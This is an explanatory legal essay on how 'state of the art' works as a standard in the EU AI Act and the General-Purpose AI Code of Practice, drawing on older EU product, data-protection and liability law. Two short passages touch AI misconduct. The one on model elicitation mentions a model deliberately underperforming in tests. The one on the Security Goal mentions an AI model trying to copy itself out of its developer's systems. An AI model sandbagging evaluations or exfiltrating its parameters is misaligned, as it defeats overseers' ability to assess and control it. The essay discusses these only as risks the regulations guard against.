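# "State of the art" as a legal standard in the EU AI Act

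## Where the phrase comes from in EU law

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. Several of its duties depend on the "state of the art", a legal benchmark that refers to the level of technique reached at a given time. Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies or bodies that develop an AI system or model and place it on the EU market. A high-risk AI system is one used in a product or field that the Act lists as high-risk, such as medical devices or hiring. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The most capable of these are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities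 that define this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Until European standards exist, providers of these models can rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) to demonstrate that they meet their obligations.

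Machine learning researchers call a model state of the art when it has the best score on some benchmark. The legal phrase mostly concerns known methods for testing a system, securing it or making it safe. A model doesn't need high scores to meet the legal standard, and one with record scores can fall short if its provider tested it carelessly. The Act uses a separate term, "high-impact capabilities", for record performance. Article 51(3) comes closest to the researchers' sense. It requires the Commission to adjust the computing threshold, when necessary, to reflect the state of the art.

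### Essential requirements and standards

The Act took both the phrase and much of its own structure from product-safety law. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) traces that structure to a February 2020 white paper, in which the Commission proposed checking high-risk AI before sale, much as the EU already checked toys, radio equipment and medical devices. The method for those products dates from 1985. Until then, European directives spelled out technical details product by product, and every member state had to agree to them, which took years. The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) limited future legislation to the "essential safety requirements", or other requirements in the general interest, that a product must meet before it can circulate freely.

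An essential requirement sets the result a product must achieve but not how to achieve it. For instance, a machine's guard must keep hands away from the blade, whatever the guard is made of. SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, a guide from a European standards project, records a preference for functional requirements like this. They are still law, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards* points out that the legislature has to word them so that they bind manufacturers and national authorities can enforce them uniformly.

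The Commission asks one of the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a technical standard that gives detail to a law. The result is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standard, but they then lose the presumption and must show in some other way that their product meets the requirements.

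In 2008 the EU brought this system under the New Legislative Framework, with shared rules for the bodies that assess products, a set menu of assessment procedures and stronger market surveillance. KAN's *Blue Guide updated*, a notice from a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, treats the older New Approach laws as part of that framework. The AI Act follows the same pattern. Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems and general-purpose models that meet harmonised standards, and Recital 121 adds that such standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". Smuha doubts that the pattern fits, because an AI system, unlike a toy, operates within social institutions, and because the product-safety approach the Commission first proposed gave no rights to the people the system is used on. The doubt has some force for the state-of-the-art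 benchmark too, since engineers can agree more easily on how to guard a blade than on how much bias to tolerate in a hiring tool.

When a law requires manufacturers to reduce a risk without specifying how far, the answer depends on what engineers can do at the time. According to a recital in the European Union's Medical Devices Directive of 1993, any duty to reduce risk was to take account of the technology and practice existing when the manufacturer designed the device, and of economic considerations compatible with a high level of protection. The legal requirements for manufacturers can therefore become stricter as technology improves, even if the law's wording stays the same.

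The most usable test comes from the Commission's guide to the 2006 Machinery Directive, which KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art* summarises. A technical solution matches the state of the art if it uses the most effective technical means available at the time, at a cost that is reasonable given the total cost of that type of machine and the seriousness of the harm. The solution must also be generally available on the market, so nobody has to install something still under development.

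Standards keep up with the state of the art less closely than the law assumes. A standard can at best describe the state of the art on the day it is published, and KAN observes that the two diverge from then on. The standards bodies' rules call for a revision once a new technology is stable and established on the market. The 2016 edition of the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, assumes that harmonised standards reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art", and the Commission would otherwise have to withdraw the presumption of conformity. Until it does, a manufacturer who follows an ageing standard keeps that presumption. With AI, the problem began earlier, while the standards were still being prepared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites the delay in preparing standards for high-risk systems as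 one reason why compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

### The standards bodies' definition

EU product laws generally use the phrase without defining it. ISO/IEC Guide 2:2004, the basic vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, defines it as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" in products, processes and services, based on "the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". Europe adopted the guide as EN 45020, and Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, reproduces the definition in its entry *state of the art* (2013).

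The word "consolidated" narrows the definition, since a striking result in a single paper is hardly a consolidated finding. "Developed" similarly suggests that prototypes don't qualify. But the definition does not require that most practitioners already use a technique, and it does not mention cost. The Commission based its definition for AI standards on this text, while the Code uses a different definition, which places the state of the art at the forefront, beyond best practice.

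### The Kalkar ladder

German law has a finer scale, which comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The statute required the operator to take every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. The administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous reactor, and referred the question to the German Federal Constitutional Court. That court upheld the statute in *Kalkar Case 1* on 8 August 1978.

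The Court conceded the main objection to undefined terms, which is that they shift the work of giving them content from the legislature to the authorities and, if someone sues, to the courts. It accepted this because it thought rigid safety rules, even if anyone could write them, would hold back both technical development and adequate safeguards, while open wording provided a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It considered some legal uncertainty tolerable where parliament would otherwise have to adopt impractical rules or none. The argument depends on the authorities' ability to keep up with technical change, and the Court thought the executive better equipped than parliament to assess risks and keep adjusting the safety measures.

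It then compared three formulas that a legislature can choose from, which lawyers have ranked from lowest to highest ever since. The lowest is the "generally accepted rules of technology", which is easy to apply but lags behind the technology. A judge needs to find out what most practitioners think and whether the technique has proved itself in use. Schmitz notes in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that German law presumes that technical standards, such as the national DIN norms, express the accepted rules. An opponent can rebut the presumption, and KAN cites a 1998 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a DIN standard may lag behind accepted practice.

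The state of the art (*Stand der Technik*) is the middle standard. A technique can qualify before the profession generally recognises it and before long use has confirmed it in practice, but there must be evidence that it is advanced and that it works. German rules on hazardous substances and industrial safety refer to comparable processes, equipment or methods that have succeeded in practice. The Court admitted that this standard makes the facts harder to establish. Counting the practitioners who accept a technique is no longer enough, so, according to Schmitz, a court or authority has to enter into technicians' disagreements.

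The highest standard, the "state of science and technology", requires the latest scientific knowledge, and so evidence from research. Commentators disagree on its scope. KAN describes it as what is technically feasible at present, while Schmitz holds that the latest knowledge counts even if no one can yet put it into practice. The full judgment supports Schmitz, because the authority must refuse the licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it. The Court did not demand absolute certainty, though, and allowed the executive to accept some residual risk.

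Techniques move down the ladder as they age. Schmitz quotes guidelines from TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, in which a security measure starts in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, turns into a generally accepted rule as its use spreads, and drops off the ladder once it loses recognition. The boundaries are blurred, and one expert may class a measure as state of the art while another classes it as a generally accepted rule. Schmitz argues that the ladder also works for EU law because it does not depend on any particular field. It is a reasonable tool, but it is German, and EU courts need not follow it. EU legislators have not chosen their words to match its levels either.

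### Four uses in EU law

Annex I of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires devices to be safe and effective, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This phrase mixes two of the Kalkar levels, because the middle level, "state of the art", does not require general recognition. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, adopts the Guide 2 definition and adds a note that equates the state of the art with what is generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine, which need not be the most advanced solution. The regulation's requirement therefore falls at the bottom of the middle level, if not on the level below. A manufacturer would look for evidence in standards, clinical guidelines and comparable devices on the market, and could usually ignore a conference paper published last month. Article 8 of the AI Act uses the same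 phrase for high-risk systems.

Data-protection law uses the phrase differently. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data to secure it appropriately, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risk to the people concerned. Schmitz infers that, because cost is listed separately, the state of the art must be an objective matter of what the market offers, regardless of what a given company can afford. That puts it on the middle rung, but as one factor among several, so an organisation may stay below it when the expense is out of proportion to the risk. Under the Machinery Directive guide, by contrast, a solution with an unreasonable cost is not state of the art at all. The outcome may often be the same, but under the GDPR the company has to justify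 the shortfall.

The GDPR does not specify where an organisation should look up what counts as state of the art. TeleTrusT's guidelines have partly filled this gap. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, presented them to European readers in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, and TeleTrusT updated them in June 2025. According to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), the guidelines have no legal force, but auditors, purchasers and supervisory authorities often refer to them.

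Industrial-emissions law uses a related phrase, "best available techniques", and unlike the other laws it defines each word. Under Article 3(10) of Directive 2010/75/EU, as Schmitz quotes it, "techniques" covers both the technology and the way an operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes a plant. "Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole. "Available" techniques are those "developed on a scale which allows implementation in the relevant industrial sector", under economically and technically viable conditions and with costs and advantages taken into account. They need not be used or produced in the member state in question, as long as they are "reasonably accessible to the operator". A laboratory process fails this test, and so does one that would ruin the industry. The definition belongs at the middle level of strictness.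 German emissions law uses both terms, and Schmitz reports a consensus that the state of the art in that law is at least as strict as the best available techniques.

This is also the only one of the four fields in which public authorities organise the drafting of a written benchmark for each sector. The Commission runs an exchange of information between member states, the industries concerned and environmental organisations. A bureau in Seville, part of the Commission's research service, convenes a technical working group for each sector, gathers performance data from operating plants and drafts a reference document. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the document's central part, the "conclusions", which the Commission then adopts as a binding decision. Authorities must base permits on the conclusions and have four years to bring existing permits into line. When the EU adopted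 the directive, it aimed to revise each reference document at least every eight years. The procedure gives operators a written standard they can consult, and its pace suits industries such as cement and paper making.

The fourth use is a defence in the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The Directive makes a producer liable for damage from a defective product without proof of fault, unless the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The United Kingdom wrote a softer test into national law, which asked whether one could have expected a producer of similar products to discover the defect. The Commission challenged this wording in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997. The Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced state of knowledge, regardless of what the individual producer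 knew or the customs and safety standards of its industry. That knowledge must also have been accessible. The Court's Advocate General had contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one by a researcher in Manchuria that appeared only in a local Chinese-language journal. The Commission still lost the case because it could not point to any British judgment that had interpreted the national wording too generously.

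This standard is close to the strictest. In a licensing law, a strict standard determines which precautions the operator must take, whereas in the liability defence it determines how much knowledge producers must show would not have revealed the defect. The stricter the standard, the less often the defence succeeds. A company can follow every accepted practice in its industry and still be liable if a published and accessible study had already described the flaw.

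The EU has replaced the 1985 directive with Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The new directive keeps the defence and its objective test, although member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions. The relevant period can now include the time when the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer that keeps updating its software may no longer be able to rely only on the state of knowledge on the day of sale.

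## What the phrase does for high-risk AI systems

The Act uses "state of the art" in duties for companies and in instructions to the Commission. The table lists the main uses since the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026.

| Provision | Content | Function of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4a(1)(b), formerly 10(5)(b) | Companies that process sensitive personal data to detect bias must protect it with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Raises a duty |
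| Article 8(1) | High-risk systems must meet their requirements, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art | Raises or limits a duty |
| Article 25(4) | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing on information and technical access, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art | Sets the content of a contract |
| Article 50(2) | Marks on AI-generated content must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, given the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art | Limits a duty |
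| Article 51(3) | The Commission must adjust the threshold for systemic-risk models when necessary | Updates a threshold |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models must respect copyright opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technologies | Raises a duty |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | Raises a duty |
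| Article 96(1) | The Commission's guidelines must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art | Guides the Commission |
| Recital 121 | Harmonised standards should normally reflect the state of the art | Describes standards |
| Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus | Safeguards against sexual images made without consent should align with state-of-the-art measures | Raises a duty |

The Act doesn't define "state of the art". The July 2026 amendment changed the definitions in Article 3, rewriting the one for "safety component" and adding two for company sizes, but it didn't add one for this phrase.

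How much the phrase requires depends on the words around it. Under Article 4a, a company may not process the sensitive data at all without state-of-the-art protection. The wording matches the old Article 10(5)(b), which Davenport reproduces in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. But the old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it to other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work.

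Article 50(2) is more lenient. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists the type of content and the cost of implementation alongside the state of the art, so a provider can cite expense to defend a weaker mark. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus is stricter, because safeguards count as adequate only if they both align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

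### Article 8(1)

Article 8(1) applies the phrase to all the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management in Article 9 to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. When meeting these requirements, providers must take into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies".

The Commission's 2021 proposal used the phrase more narrowly. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) quotes the proposed Article 9(3), which applied it only to risk management measures and added "including as reflected in relevant harmonised standards or common specifications". The final Act moved the phrase to Article 8, so it now also applies directly to data quality, human oversight and the other requirements. The Act also dropped the reference to standards, so a provider can look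 for the state of the art elsewhere, and must do so while standards are missing.

As in medical-device law, the words "generally acknowledged" mean that a provider only has to keep up with methods the field already recognises. The plain-language summary in *Article 8*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, isn't legally binding and obscures this limit by referring to "the latest developments in AI technology". A company that relied on the summary would follow new research closely, although under the legal text it could wait until the field has accepted the results.

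"Taking into account" is also weaker than "complying with". A provider has to consider accepted methods but may depart from them for a good reason, such as when a standard test doesn't suit its type of system. It would need to explain that choice if an authority asked.

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk can be judged acceptable. The state of the art helps show which risks a competent provider should know about and which remedies exist.

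Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the natural reference is the performance of comparable systems. If most products that read X-rays find 95% of fractures, a provider whose system finds 80% will have trouble calling that appropriate. Robustness, a system's ability to keep working despite errors and unexpected inputs, also depends on what engineers can achieve. For example, an attacker may alter an image slightly so that a model misreads it. The provider should use the defences that the field accepts, but if none of them stops every such attack, Article 15 can't sensibly require complete protection. The same goes for cybersecurity, where the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 8(1) thus makes the strictness of these duties depend on how good the field's methods are.

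### The definition in the standardisation request

The closest thing to an official definition of "state of the art" is in the Commission's standardisation request, which asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) quotes the definition and connects it with Article 8. The definition reuses the text of ISO/IEC Guide 2 and adds that the technical capability must be "accepted as good practice in technology". It also adds that the state of the art "does not necessarily imply" the latest research if that research is still experimental or technologically immature.

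The requirement of acceptance appears to have been added late. The December 2022 draft that Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote has the sentence about experimental research but not the words about good practice. With those words, the definition is close to the lowest level of the Kalkar ladder, the generally accepted rules of technology. The sentence on research allows standards writers to include a recent technique if they think it is ready, but doesn't require them to.

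The request is addressed to the standards bodies, so its definition doesn't bind providers, market authorities or courts. A court could give "generally acknowledged" in Article 8 a different meaning. That seems unlikely, because both texts tie the state of the art to acceptance in the field, and a provider that follows the eventual standards will in effect follow the request's definition.

Gipiškis and colleagues show how the definition works in practice. They catalogued risks from general-purpose AI and measures against them, and marked some of the measures as experimental. The literature often shows that these measures have an effect, but researchers know little about their drawbacks or still regard them as research. Gipiškis and colleagues did not mark any sources of risk as experimental, and they treat knowledge of all of them as part of the state of the art. If they are right, a provider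 may have to recognise a risk for which the field has no accepted remedy. The provider could not plead ignorance, and would have to decide whether the system is acceptable without a remedy.

### Late standards and new dates

In their guide *Standard Setting* (2022, updated July 2025), Pouget, Holtman and Emborg describe what a standard could add to Articles 8 and 9. It could specify to whom a risk must be acceptable, when a provider should consult the people affected, and which techniques are suitable for estimating the remaining risk. It could also list hazards that practitioners should know about. Pouget et al. don't expect many numerical limits. Food-safety experts can set a maximum lead content and test samples against it, but AI has too many uses and too short a record for that. Companies would therefore still need expert judgement to apply the standards.

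The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC began work in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission adopted its formal request for standards in May 2023 and asked for delivery by 30 April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the committee missed that date and a second one in August 2025. Pouget and colleagues record that in August 2024 the committee's chair expected the standards by the end of 2025. By May 2025, according to media reports on an internal timeline, most were expected shortly after 2 August 2026 and would cover only part of the law.

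Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first Official Journal reference to a harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. European Parliament Research lists the rest as still under development. Quality management falls under Article 17, outside the section that Article 8(1) governs. As of October 2026, then, providers had no harmonised standard for risk management, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, the duties the phrase applies to most directly.

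The standards are late partly because the committee started before the law was final, and the Commission had to revise its request after the Act appeared in July 2024. The procedure is also slow. According to Pouget and colleagues, CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts who write the drafts, and the experts must reach consensus before a draft can move on. National standards bodies then send comments, which often conflict, and very negative comments can force a rewrite and a second round. European standards for medical devices and radio equipment also came late.

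The search for consensus affects a standard's content as well as its timing. A working group can settle a dispute by leaving out the disputed material, so the standard may not cover everything the Commission requested. Questions such as how much bias to tolerate seem likely to be left out. Outsiders can't easily follow these choices, because the experts may not reveal their discussions or working drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called on the Commission to make the process more open.

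The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties because of the delay. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July 2026 as the amendment's publication date, with entry into force three days later. The extension for hiring tools therefore took effect six days before the old deadline. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

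Some systems will be exempt from the benchmark for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) Article 8(1) applies once the provider significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason not to redesign ageing systems, even when better safeguards have become accepted practice.

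Without a harmonised standard or official substitute, a provider has to interpret the Act for itself. Pouget and colleagues mention books, guides, websites and legal opinions as possible help. International standards such as ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, can also help, but none of these sources gives a presumption of conformity. A provider of a biometric system in this position also can't assess its own system and must go to an outside body.

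The official substitute is a "common specification", a set of technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. Recital 121 of the AI Act describes it as an exceptional fallback. Delay is one of the permitted grounds for adopting one, but the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. As of July 2025, the Commission had announced no plan to use this power. The AI Act also provides another route for cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Commission must also publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027.

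### Where a provider may stop

A provider can nearly always add one more safeguard, so it needs to know when it has done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a provider can't determine this from the state of the art. They wrote about the 2021 proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and their evidence comes from medical devices, where the same wording had already caused problems.

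In 2010 the Commission objected to ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, because it let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution against the reduction in risk. After the standard changed, the organisations that certify devices reported that they were unsure where to stop reducing risk. At least one publication advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Assessors came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible, so in practice manufacturers could meet an apparently absolute duty by doing what the industry already did.

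Fraser and Bello y Villarino call the meaning of "state of the art" vague "to the point of being circular". They can't tell whether standards must match an existing state of the art or determine it themselves. If the phrase only means current good practice, it doesn't explain why practice should stop where it does.

The circularity objection is weaker against the final texts. The request now refers to accepted good practice, and under Recital 121 standards should reflect the state of the art, so practice comes first and the standard records it. This works well in an old industry, but in a young one, companies may wait to learn from the standard what is accepted while the committee looks to companies for practices to write down. The definition is then logically sound but doesn't help companies or the committee much.

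The complaint about the missing stopping point is harder to answer. One reply draws on proportionality and on a rule from safety engineering that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and some are too small to matter. For risks in between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. On this reading, the state of the art determines which steps are available, and proportionality determines which of them a provider must take. The acceptable level of risk then falls over time, because a bias that nobody can remove today becomes unacceptable once an affordable remedy is in general use.

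The final Act gives this reading some support. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and it refers to an "appropriate balance" between the requirements. Under Recital 64, measures should also be proportionate. But the wording of Article 9 changed from "as far as possible" to "as far as technically feasible", which still doesn't mention cost, whereas Article 50(2) does. The history of ISO 14971 also counts against this reading, since the rule the Commission rejected there was ALARP. A court would probably read some proportionality into Article 9, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law, but a provider that refuses an accepted safeguard only because of its cost would still be taking a risk.

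ALARP also needs a way to compare costs with harms, which is difficult when the harm is discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool selects 20% of male applicants and 14% of equally qualified women. An accepted method of rebalancing the training data narrows the gap from six percentage points to three, and further work would reduce it to two at ten times the cost. The state of the art clearly calls for the rebalancing, and proportionality might excuse the provider from the further work, but neither determines whether a three-point gap is acceptable to the women it affects.

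Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer an open test of reasonableness, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and the loss of useful functions. They concede that this involves value judgements, so they want regulators and affected groups to take part in making them. The European Parliament's draft would have involved experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant". The final Article 9 contains no such requirement and does not specify who must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

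## What the phrase demands of systemic-risk models

Article 55(1) of the Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties and uses "state of the art" in only one of them. Under point (a), providers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*). This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. Point (c) requires them to report serious incidents. Point (d) requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

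Read literally, Article 55(1) requires a provider's testing methods to keep up with the state of the art, while its safeguards and security only have to be good enough for the risk. The difference makes sense because an authority can check whether a safeguard works by attacking it. When an evaluation finds nothing alarming, the result alone doesn't show whether the model is harmless or the test was poor, so the law has to regulate the testing method.

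### Three linked definitions

The Act doesn't specify which protocols would do. The Code's Safety and Security chapter provides more detail, and its official text is on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's home page. Nine independent experts wrote the chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, define three terms that depend on one another:

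- "Best practice" is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative still.

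Best practice is thus the lowest level, followed by the state of the art and then by methods that go beyond it. The level a provider chooses is "appropriate" if it is high enough for the risk.

The Commission's standardisation request for high-risk systems sets the state of the art lower, at accepted good practice, which is roughly what the Code calls best practice. A method that every leading provider uses and trusts could therefore be state of the art under the request but not under the Code. A company that trains a systemic-risk model and builds a hiring tool on it could test the tool with long-accepted methods, but would need newer ones for the model if research had advanced.

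The Code's definition is close to the top of the Kalkar ladder, because research can put a method at the forefront before it is widely used. The definition doesn't specify whether other providers must be able to obtain the method. They can't adopt a rival's unpublished technique, even if it is the best. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem in product liability and counted only accessible knowledge. The same limit would make sense here.

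Defining the state of the art as "beyond best practice" also means that a new testing method stops qualifying once all providers adopt it and agree that it is the best, because it has then become best practice. This is true even if nobody has yet invented anything better. Recital (i) of the Code, which calls for an interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating risk, probably prevents the absurd result that everyone falls short by using the best method there is. The definition does prevent providers from setting a low bar by agreeing among themselves, which matters because the group is so small. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, the drafters say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

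### Where the Code requires the forefront

Signatories, the providers that have signed the Code, take on the following duties:

| Provision of the Code | Subject | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Creating the safety framework | State of the art |
| Measure 1.3 | Updating the safety framework | At least state of the art |
| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations | At least state of the art |
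| Measure 3.3 | Risk modelling methods | At least state of the art |
| Measure 3.4 | Risk estimation methods | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 2.2 | Benchmarks for showing that a model is as safe as an earlier one | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 3.2 | Model elicitation | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests of whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art |
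| Measure 5.1 | Safety mitigations | Appropriate |
| Measure 6.2 | Security mitigations | Appropriate to the Security Goal |

The missing "at least" in Measure 1.1 is unlikely to matter, since otherwise a company could breach the Code by writing a framework better than the state of the art.

In its safety framework, a signatory describes how it manages systemic risk, including the capability levels at which it will add safeguards. It's hard to say what makes a framework state of the art. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final Code contains less detail on frameworks than earlier versions did, and suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a consensus in the market. Under the Code's definitions, however, a consensus among providers would establish only best practice.

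The duty is more concrete for model elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities during testing. Suppose a model fails to break into a test network at the first attempt but succeeds when testers give it a command line, more computing time and many tries. A report based on the first attempt would understate the danger. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of this error and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being tested, and the tools and software with which customers will probably use it. An outsider can check these two minimums even if nobody can say exactly where the forefront of elicitation is.

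Risk modelling means working out the paths by which a model could cause a given harm, and risk estimation means judging how likely and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues accept estimates ranging from a label such as "moderate" to a probability range combined with a range of damage in euros. State-of-the-art estimation therefore doesn't have to be numerical. Both duties fall under point (b) of Article 55(1), which does not mention the state of the art, so the Code applies the phrase more widely than the Act does.

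Signatories must also keep up with the state of the art after release. They must assess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. If evaluation methods improve materially, a signatory may have to update its report on a model already on the market. Providers of older high-risk systems, by contrast, can avoid the new requirements by leaving the design unchanged.

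### Safeguards and the Security Goal

Safety mitigations include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and restricting access to vetted users. Measure 5.1 requires these mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against attempts to get around them. A signatory may use ordinary best practice if that is sufficient.

"Appropriate" can be stricter than "state of the art". Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the best available filter still lets too many dangerous answers through, the signatory must find something better, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The Kalkar judgment treated missing precautions the same way. However, the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the AI Office.

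For security, each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. The main concern is theft of the model's parameters, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. The goal must cover at least outside attackers and insiders. The outside attacker is a non-state group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The insider may be an employee or an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Signatories must also cover any other attackers, possibly including states, that they expect given the model's capabilities.

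Appendix 4 lists security objectives and a measure for achieving each. For example, a signatory would protect stored parameters by encrypting them with at least 256-bit security and keeping a register of every device that holds a copy. It may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in its report to the AI Office. It may also strengthen security in stages as the model becomes more capable. The security commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

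### Two ways to avoid the usual method

Recital (a) of the Code connects the two standards by recognising that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already included this idea, but only for evaluations. To avoid unnecessary work, it did not require a more sophisticated test if a simple but rigorous one showed beyond reasonable doubt that a model lacked the ability to cause a given level of harm.

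A provider could therefore start with a public set of biology questions. If the model did very badly, the provider might skip a human uplift study, an expensive experiment that compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. But the bad score is conclusive only if the model performed as well as it could and the questions covered the abilities that matter. To confirm both, the provider may need the advanced elicitation it hoped to avoid. The exception will help most with models that are far from dangerous in a particular field, and less with frontier models.

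Under Recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety or security by other, more efficient means, its innovation should count as advancing the state of the art. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already included a similar principle, referring to "less burdensome" approaches. The principle protects a company that finds a more efficient method from the objection that nobody else uses it.

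Equal results can be hard to demonstrate. For encryption or access controls, a company can hire attackers and compare how far they get. Showing that two ways of estimating the risk of a biological attack are equally good is much harder, because nobody knows the true risk. The recital is therefore likely to be more useful for security than for risk assessment. Recitals also only guide interpretation, so a signatory that relied on either recital to depart from a measure would need to explain how it still served the measure's purpose. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their justifications when they rely on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or something more innovative.

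### How the definition changed

The Commission's third draft, published in March 2025, defined the state of the art as the most up-to-date stage of development in methods that reflected the forefront of research, technology and practical experience. It did not yet place that forefront beyond best practice. To establish that a method qualified, either industry consensus, such as an industry standard, had to objectively and reasonably support it, or the AI Office had to confirm it in guidance. The Office could also disqualify evaluation methods by listing them as insufficient.

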